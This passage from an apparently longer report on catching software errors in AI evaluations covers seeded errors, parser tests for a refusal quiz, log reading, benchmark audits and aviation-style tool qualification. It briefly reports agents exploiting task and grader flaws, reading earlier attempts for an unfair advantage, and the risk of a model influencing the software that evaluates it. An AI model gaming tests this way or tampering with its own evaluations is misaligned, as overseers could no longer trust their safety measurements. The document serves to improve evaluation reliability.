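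Testers can also seed errors into the work that a grader reads. They should check the unaltered work first, as *PDFa11yMut* (2026) does with PDF files, so that they don't mistake an existing fault for a seeded one. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) starts with 134 correct programs, inserts defects into some copies and, as a control, makes harmless edits to others, such as adding a comment. A grader that lowers its score for both is reacting to the change rather than the defect. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) warns that a grader can catch more seeded errors by reporting more problems, many of which may not exist, so people still have to review the false alarms.

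The share of seeded errors that the checks catch is only a rough guide to the share of real errors they would catch, because people seed only the faults they can imagine. The estimate is also imprecise when few errors are seeded. If the checks catch 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

### Checking the environment and counting broken runs

Before a run, a script inside the sandbox should check the test's assumptions. If the test is supposed to be offline, the script confirms that it cannot reach an outside website. It also checks that the target responds, that the machine has enough memory and disk space, and that the command for giving up works. Such a script could have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests within seconds, and the broken exit command that kept the early version of Opus 4.6 from quitting. A check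 at the start misses later changes, such as the target shutting down after 24 hours, so long runs need repeated checks.

The script should also look for leftovers from earlier runs. KernelBench left correct results in GPU memory, where an agent's program could read them. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history of earlier attempts.

Tasks that use live websites can break even when the benchmark doesn't change. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, this understated a leading open agent's score by 28 percentage points.

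When a run breaks, the harness should count it separately instead of recording it as a model failure. The tester can then work out how far off the success rate could be. If 500 attempts produce 300 successes and 50 broken runs, the rate without breakdowns could have been anywhere from 60% to 70%, so the tester would have to repeat the broken runs to tell whether the model exceeds a danger threshold of 65%.

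Refusals and unreadable replies also need separate counts. These would have shown at once that whether the ReAct scaffold's effect on Gemini 3 Pro was positive or negative depended on how Gringras treated unreadable replies. Separate counts don't help if the evaluation software records a failure as an ordinary answer, as when faulty serving software returns fluent but worse text.

### A test plan for a refusal quiz

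A hypothetical multiple-choice refusal test shows how to combine these practices. It has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, each with four possible replies, one of which is a refusal. In each half of the test, the refusal appears equally often under A, B, C and D.

In one item, a user wants to break into a neighbor's email account, and option B is the refusal. The software must sort the model's answer into one of five categories: refusal, help, declined quiz, unreadable answer, or broken run.

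| Input to the parser | Expected output | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | Refusal | The basic case does not work |
| "(b)" in bold type | Refusal | The parser accepts only plain capitals |
| "A refusal is best, so B." | Refusal | The parser takes the article "A" for an answer |
| "B is tempting, but I would send C." | Help | The parser takes the first letter |
| "B or C" | Unreadable | The parser picks one of two answers |
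| "I can't help with that." | Declined the quiz | The parser forces free text into a category |
| Empty reply | Unreadable | Silence counts as a refusal |
| "Too many requests" error from the provider | Broken run | An outage counts as an answer |
| "D", after the tester moves the refusal to D | Refusal | The code assumes a fixed position |

"I can't help with that" has its own category because the model may be rejecting the quiz instead of choosing a reply to the user.

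The tester then runs the whole test with three scripted substitutes and one real model.

| Model | Expected refusals, harmful requests | Expected refusals, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always picks the refusal | 100 | 100 |
| Script that always answers "B" | 25 | 25 |
| Script that returns nothing | 0, with 100 unreadable | 0, with 100 unreadable |
| Copy fine-tuned to help with everything | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

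The scripts ignore the prompt, so they can't reveal a wrong chat template. The fine-tuned copy might reveal one. The tester should also print the exact tokens sent to the model for a few items and look for missing options or doubled markers.

Next, a colleague writes a second parser from the written rules without seeing the first one. Both parsers process 300 stored replies, and the two programmers read every reply on which the parsers disagree. Finally, the tester deliberately adds ten faults to the code. One fault makes the parser take the first letter, and the test reply ending in "C" catches it. Another makes the parser always treat B as the refusal, and the test item with the refusal moved to D catches it. If the tests miss a fault, the tester adds a new test.

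### Reading the logs

All of these tests require somebody to anticipate the kind of fault. Reading logs can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. Gringras, for example, found the pronoun error by reading replies next to their scores. Whoever reads the logs should sample successes, failures and unreadable replies separately and check whether each was scored fairly. Rarer faults, such as the exposed reasoning in Anthropic's training, take more logs to find. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats log reading as quality control and demonstrates it on the hacking challenges in Cybench.

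The log must contain the model's input, its actions, the results returned to it and the grader's input. A log that stores only a list of messages, without the final tokens, will not show errors in the chat template.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading logs can change a result, using the logs of 13 models on TauBench's 50 airline tasks. To learn what to look for, they started with tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks that stronger models failed relatively often. Two language models then judged whether each failure was the agent's fault, and people checked the verdicts. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine conflicted with the airline's written rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

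The main score was the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the set of 50 raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, agents had consistently solved 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and 10 of those were sound, so they had almost never solved the faulty tasks consistently.

This procedure checked only recorded failures, so it could not find false successes, such as those of the empty-reply agent on the same benchmark. Reading successes can change a result just as much. OpenAI reports that METR's test first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes had exploited flaws in the tasks or graders, and when those successes were not counted, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

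Reading the logs can also uncover dangers that don't show up in a score, even when the score is correct. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the airline tasks, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often as Gemini.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark requires reading logs, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Long logs require language models as readers, and these models make errors of their own. Kirgis and colleagues respond that finding a particular behavior in a log is much easier than doing the task.

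### How many faults models find

Several studies have measured how well models find faults in benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and environment settings, and asked them to find contradictions. In one confirmed case, the instructions asked for drugs in a standard chemical notation, but the grader searched for a drug's name. For an independent comparison, the researchers used 50 biology tasks from BixBench, in which experts had corrected 24 faults.

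*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of a similar system with repairs Terminal-Bench's maintainers had made independently.

| Reader | Material | Known faults | Share of known faults found | Share of findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | TauBench logs | 25 faulty tasks | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | TauBench logs | 25 faulty tasks | 96% | 73% |
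| Claude Opus 4.6 | BixBench task files | 24 | 54% | 39% |
| Five models together | BixBench task files | 24 | 83% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench files and logs | 21 | 67% | 58% |

The TauBench detection rates may be too high, because the people who decided which tasks were faulty started from the models' findings. For comparison, a separate human review by Amazon found 80% of these faulty tasks, and 83% of the tasks it flagged were among them.

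The last column probably understates the models' accuracy, because the lists of known faults are incomplete. In BixBench, all five models detected that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error the experts had not flagged. Wang and colleagues checked findings by hand and found that 73% of 56 serious ones based on task files were correct. Of 25 findings that also drew on logs, 92% were correct, though these all came from SWE-bench Verified.

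Checking the 50 BixBench tasks with all five models cost less than $15. But the models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and people had to sort them.

Wang and colleagues also examined the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a serious fault in 25.7%. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%. If about 73% of the flagged safety tasks are really faulty, roughly three in ten of all the safety tasks have a serious fault. This estimate is crude because the 73% comes from a hand-checked sample that was not specific to safety tests.

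All these detection rates are for faults in individual tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would find a fault in shared software, such as METR's penalty or DeepSpeed's optimizer bug.

### Models that help build their own tests

Developers also use models to write and repair evaluation software. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tools that measure it.

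Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its current training was unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation.

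Anthropic's reasoning is partly circular if its evidence about the model's goals came from software that the model helped debug. Even without intending sabotage, a model can introduce a bug and then overlook it when asked to review the code.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the BixBench results allow a rough test of this. The five models each missed between 46% and 67% of the 24 faults. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about 5% of the faults in common, or roughly one, but they missed four in common. Some faults may have been hard to find, but models from three companies overlooked many of the same ones. Two copies of the same model would probably share more misses.

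People can reduce this risk by writing the expected outputs before a model writes any code, and by storing them where the model cannot change them. They should also choose the seeded errors themselves or get them from a model from another developer, because a model that writes both the errors and the checks may plant only errors that its checks can detect.

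## Requirements before a result supports a decision

Evaluators cannot run all of these tests on every number they compute, so how much they check has to depend on how they will use the number. An error in an exploratory experiment may only waste some time. But Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety evaluations help the company decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Aviation has long had a rule for deciding how much checking is needed.

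### Tool qualification in aviation

Companies that write aircraft software use other programs to check it. If a checking program misses an error, the error may end up in an aircraft. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, a linked standard for the tools, address this risk. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way, though not the only way, to meet its safety rules.

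Under DO-178C, a company has to qualify a tool that replaces or automates a required check if nobody verifies the tool's output. This means producing evidence that the tool works for that particular job. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the aim is confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces.

How much evidence the company needs depends on the tool's role and on how much harm the aircraft software could do if it failed, from level A (most harm) to level D (least). The table gives the qualification level for each combination, from 1 (strictest) to 5 (least strict).

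| Role of the tool | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks something, and its result also justifies skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only checks something | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows differ because aviation relies on several successive checks, each of which may catch what the others miss. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that more depends on a tool when its result justifies removing another check. At level 4, the tool's developer must describe everything the tool does and verify that it matches the description. A company without this evidence may still use the tool at level 5, but gets credit only for the check the tool itself performs.

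Qualification applies to a particular use, so the company also has to test the tool in the environment where it will run. If the tool or the environment changes, the company works out what the change could affect and repeats the relevant checks.

### Applying the rule to a grader

Suppose a company may release a model without extra safeguards if a grader puts the model's success rate on a dangerous task below a threshold. The grader resembles a checking tool because it can fail to detect a danger but cannot create one. It belongs in the bottom row of the table if experts also try to misuse the model regardless of the score, and in the middle row if the company skips those expert tests because the score was low.

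The comparison is imperfect. Even for level A software, a checking tool needs only level 4, but a company that relies on a single evaluation has no other checks. A grader of free text also has to judge replies that nobody described in advance, unlike a program that checks code against a written style guide. Evaluators therefore need to measure the grader's error rates as well as document how it works.

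The formula for marking errors shows how accurate a grader must be for a result to support a decision. The hacking test from the first section had a threshold of 0.30. If the grader never accepts a wrong solution, the observed rate is *p*(1 − *m*), where *p* is the true rate and *m* is the share of real successes the grader misses. The true rate is then below 0.30 only if 1 − *m* is greater than the observed rate divided by 0.30.

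To test this, evaluators can send *n* known successes through the pipeline. A pipeline that misses a share *m* recognizes all of them with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. If it does recognize them all, the evaluators can be 95% confident that *m* is small enough when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(observed rate / threshold)

| Observed success rate | Largest tolerable share of missed successes | Known successes the pipeline must recognize |
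|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 67% | 3 |
| 0.22 | 27% | 10 |
| 0.28 | 7% | 44 |
| 0.29 | 3% | 89 |

Results just below the threshold need much more of this checking than results far below it. The numbers are minimums because the calculation treats the observed rate as exact. With 100 attempts, a rate of 0.29 has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so it would be weak evidence of safety even with a perfect grader. The known successes also have to resemble the model's own, because testing a parser on ten flags in plain type doesn't show whether it misses flags in bold.

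A company could similarly adjust its other checks to the stakes. In this possible scheme, each row adds to the requirements above it.

| Use of the result | Checks to complete first |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to study next | A small trial run and a look at some of the replies |
| Publishing a comparison of models | Known-answer tests, and the same grader for every model |
| Permitting a release alongside other safety tests | Known successes sent through the whole pipeline, and a reading of failed attempts |
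| Permitting a release in place of other safety tests, or releasing a model's weights | A second implementation, seeded errors, and an outside reviewer with access to the code and logs |

Releasing the weights belongs in the last row because the developer cannot take them back if the test was wrong. A result above the threshold also needs checking, since a false alarm can delay a useful product or direct safety work at the wrong problem, but a developer who gets such a result already has a reason to look for errors.

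### What current guidance covers

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses software errors most directly. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran the joint tests on Llama. The paper warns evaluators that they may be testing a degraded model because of "inference engine bugs, chat template misconfigurations" or changes by the provider. It recommends starting with small runs, reading transcripts, comparing automatic grades with human ones, and keeping full logs with the exact version of the code.

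One of its recommendations offers little protection. Evaluators are supposed to detect a degraded model by comparing their results on an exploratory set with published scores, but the suggested set has two to five items. If a serving bug lowered a model's expected score from 80% to 60%, the faulty setup would still get at least four of five items right about 34% of the time. An unreleased model may also have no published score to compare against.

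The document mainly covers automated tests of capability. It does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, or the interpretation of results. Many of the practices also apply to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for sandboxes and scaffolds. So it does not directly cover the refusal graders and supposedly offline environments that caused some of the most misleading safety results.

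Much of this advice builds on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices to support the "validity, transparency, and reproducibility" of evaluations. The practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The international network refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on writing evaluation code. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. The network was still citing the initial draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in November, on evaluating how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task, with comments open until 22 February.

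In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim the test supports, what system the evaluators tested, how much computing effort they allowed and how they checked the result. It wants evaluators to treat "broken problems" (including wrong answer keys, missing files, unreliable services and unfair scoring) as a standard risk. This covers many of the faults in CORE-Bench and SWE-bench, but OpenAI gives no specific advice on testing parsers or the code that combines results. It also leaves broken problems out of its closing list of checks that future standards should require evaluators to report.

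In a UK AISI hacking test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should report such a result as a lower bound. A lower bound above a danger threshold can justify extra safeguards, but one below the threshold cannot justify leaving them out, because the model might still exceed the threshold with a larger budget.

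In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers "the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluations", but some of its questions could still help expose a software error. A report should include an example item with the model's response, describe quality control for the grading criteria, and state whether anyone compared an automatic grader with people or with other graders. It should also state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. However, a developer could answer every question honestly without knowing that its parser was faulty.

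European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. As the international network summarizes it, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Internal validity means that the result is sound under the conditions of the test, so this requirement implicitly covers software errors. Reproducibility offers limited protection against them, because faulty code can produce the same wrong answer every time. Anyone who reran METR's curve-fitting code on the same data would have got the same inflated time horizons.

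ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds that predates current language models, has the most demanding rules on software. A laboratory must ensure that systems that process its data are "validated for functionality" before use, and must validate any changes before they take effect. If it discovers faulty work, it must consider whether earlier results are affected and, where necessary, notify its customers. If it amends a report, it must identify what changed.

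ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories assume that commercial software in general use is sufficiently validated if they use it within its intended range. This assumption would be risky for AI evaluation. DeepSpeed was widely used, but it still had a bug that silently discarded most of the data in each training step.

### Outside review and published corrections

Outsiders found several of the errors described so far. Carlini found the grading faults in CORE-Bench, and two separate teams traced the broken ROME edits to the code. They succeeded partly because they could run the software themselves. Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinize.

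Some secrecy is justified, because the details of a test for biological weapons knowledge could help somebody misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in their public report. The body would also need the code and logs to find software errors, because a description of the method covers only what the software was supposed to do.

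OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. It also asks anyone testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent interface. Running this baseline reduces the risk that a poor scaffold will make a model look less capable than it is, but a fault in Codex could then affect several evaluators' results. Common harnesses such as Inspect involve the same trade-off. They get more testing than code that one team writes for itself, but an error in one can lead several teams to the same wrong result.

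Review also has to lead to corrections that people will find. METR keeps a dated log of changes next to its time horizons. Anthropic added a clarification to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card after publishing it, and openly withdrew its first explanation of the hacking incidents. Its disclosure that a large training error had affected Opus 4.6 was harder to find because it appeared in a report on a different model. ROME's original repository has no warning.

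A useful correction lists the affected results with their old and new values, and states whether any decision depended on them. A version number alone does not give this information. In the international network's example numbering scheme, a major version marks a significant change to the evaluation's design, and a patch version marks a bug fix. Gringras's change to one regular expression would have been a patch, yet it removed most of the gap between two agent frameworks.

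If the old result helped justify a release, the developer should also reconsider that release. The developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers. If the model's weights are public, the correction may come too late to change anything except how people prepare for misuse.

### Objections about time, uncertainty and cost

The full aviation procedure would be too slow for most AI evaluations. A benchmark may stop being useful within a year because the best models can solve nearly all of it, and developers may have little time between finishing a model and releasing it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that different teams often conduct and review dangerous-capability evaluations under intense time pressure, but note that this makes errors more likely.

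The objection is weaker for software that many tests share than for individual test items. ROME's faulty code was in use for about two years before anyone traced the problem. METR's curve-fitting mistake remained after METR moved to a new harness and a larger set of tasks. Checking shared software once, and again after each change, benefits many tests. Evaluators can also prepare known successes and deliberately harmful models before the new model arrives.

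If there is still no time for a check, the company can reasonably copy aviation's fallback for tools without enough evidence. It can use the result, but it should claim less from it and keep the other safety tests.

Another objection is that many errors are smaller than the stated uncertainty. For example, METR's corrected time horizon for Opus 4.6 was well inside the original confidence interval, so someone who had based a decision on the upper end of that interval would have had no reason to change it. The objection holds when decision-makers use the unfavorable end of the interval, but not when they compare the central estimate with a threshold.

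Many software errors are much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the score. LLaMA-65B's disputed MMLU score had a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, while the estimated effect of a tokenization bug was about 5 points, or roughly twelve standard errors. A larger test narrows the confidence interval but does not correct software errors.

Checks vary greatly in the money and time they require. The model audit of BixBench cost less than $15, not counting the time people spent sorting the findings, while Redwood Research's proposed process for keeping reasoning away from the reward code would have taken a couple of weeks to set up. These amounts are small for a company that trains frontier models, but a small outside evaluator may have to choose between checks. The international network considers it an open question which checks should come first. Ghosh argues that reusing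 existing tasks and tools gives evaluators more time for validation, though this works only if the reused parts are sound.

In formal verification, a program checks a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. This can take far more work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, which would be too much for a whole evaluation harness.

Formal verification is more realistic for small components whose correct behavior is easy to write down. A proof could show that splitting a batch does not change the total gradient, or that ROME's code computes the published formula, at least if the proof ignores rounding.

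Other components have no complete specification. No formula defines every way a model might word a refusal, so evaluators would still have to test a refusal grader on examples. A specification can also contain the same mistake as the code. If someone had copied the formula from METR's old software into a specification, a proof would have confirmed that the software applied the penalty as specified. A person who knew what METR meant to calculate would still have had to read the specification and notice that the penalty was too strong.
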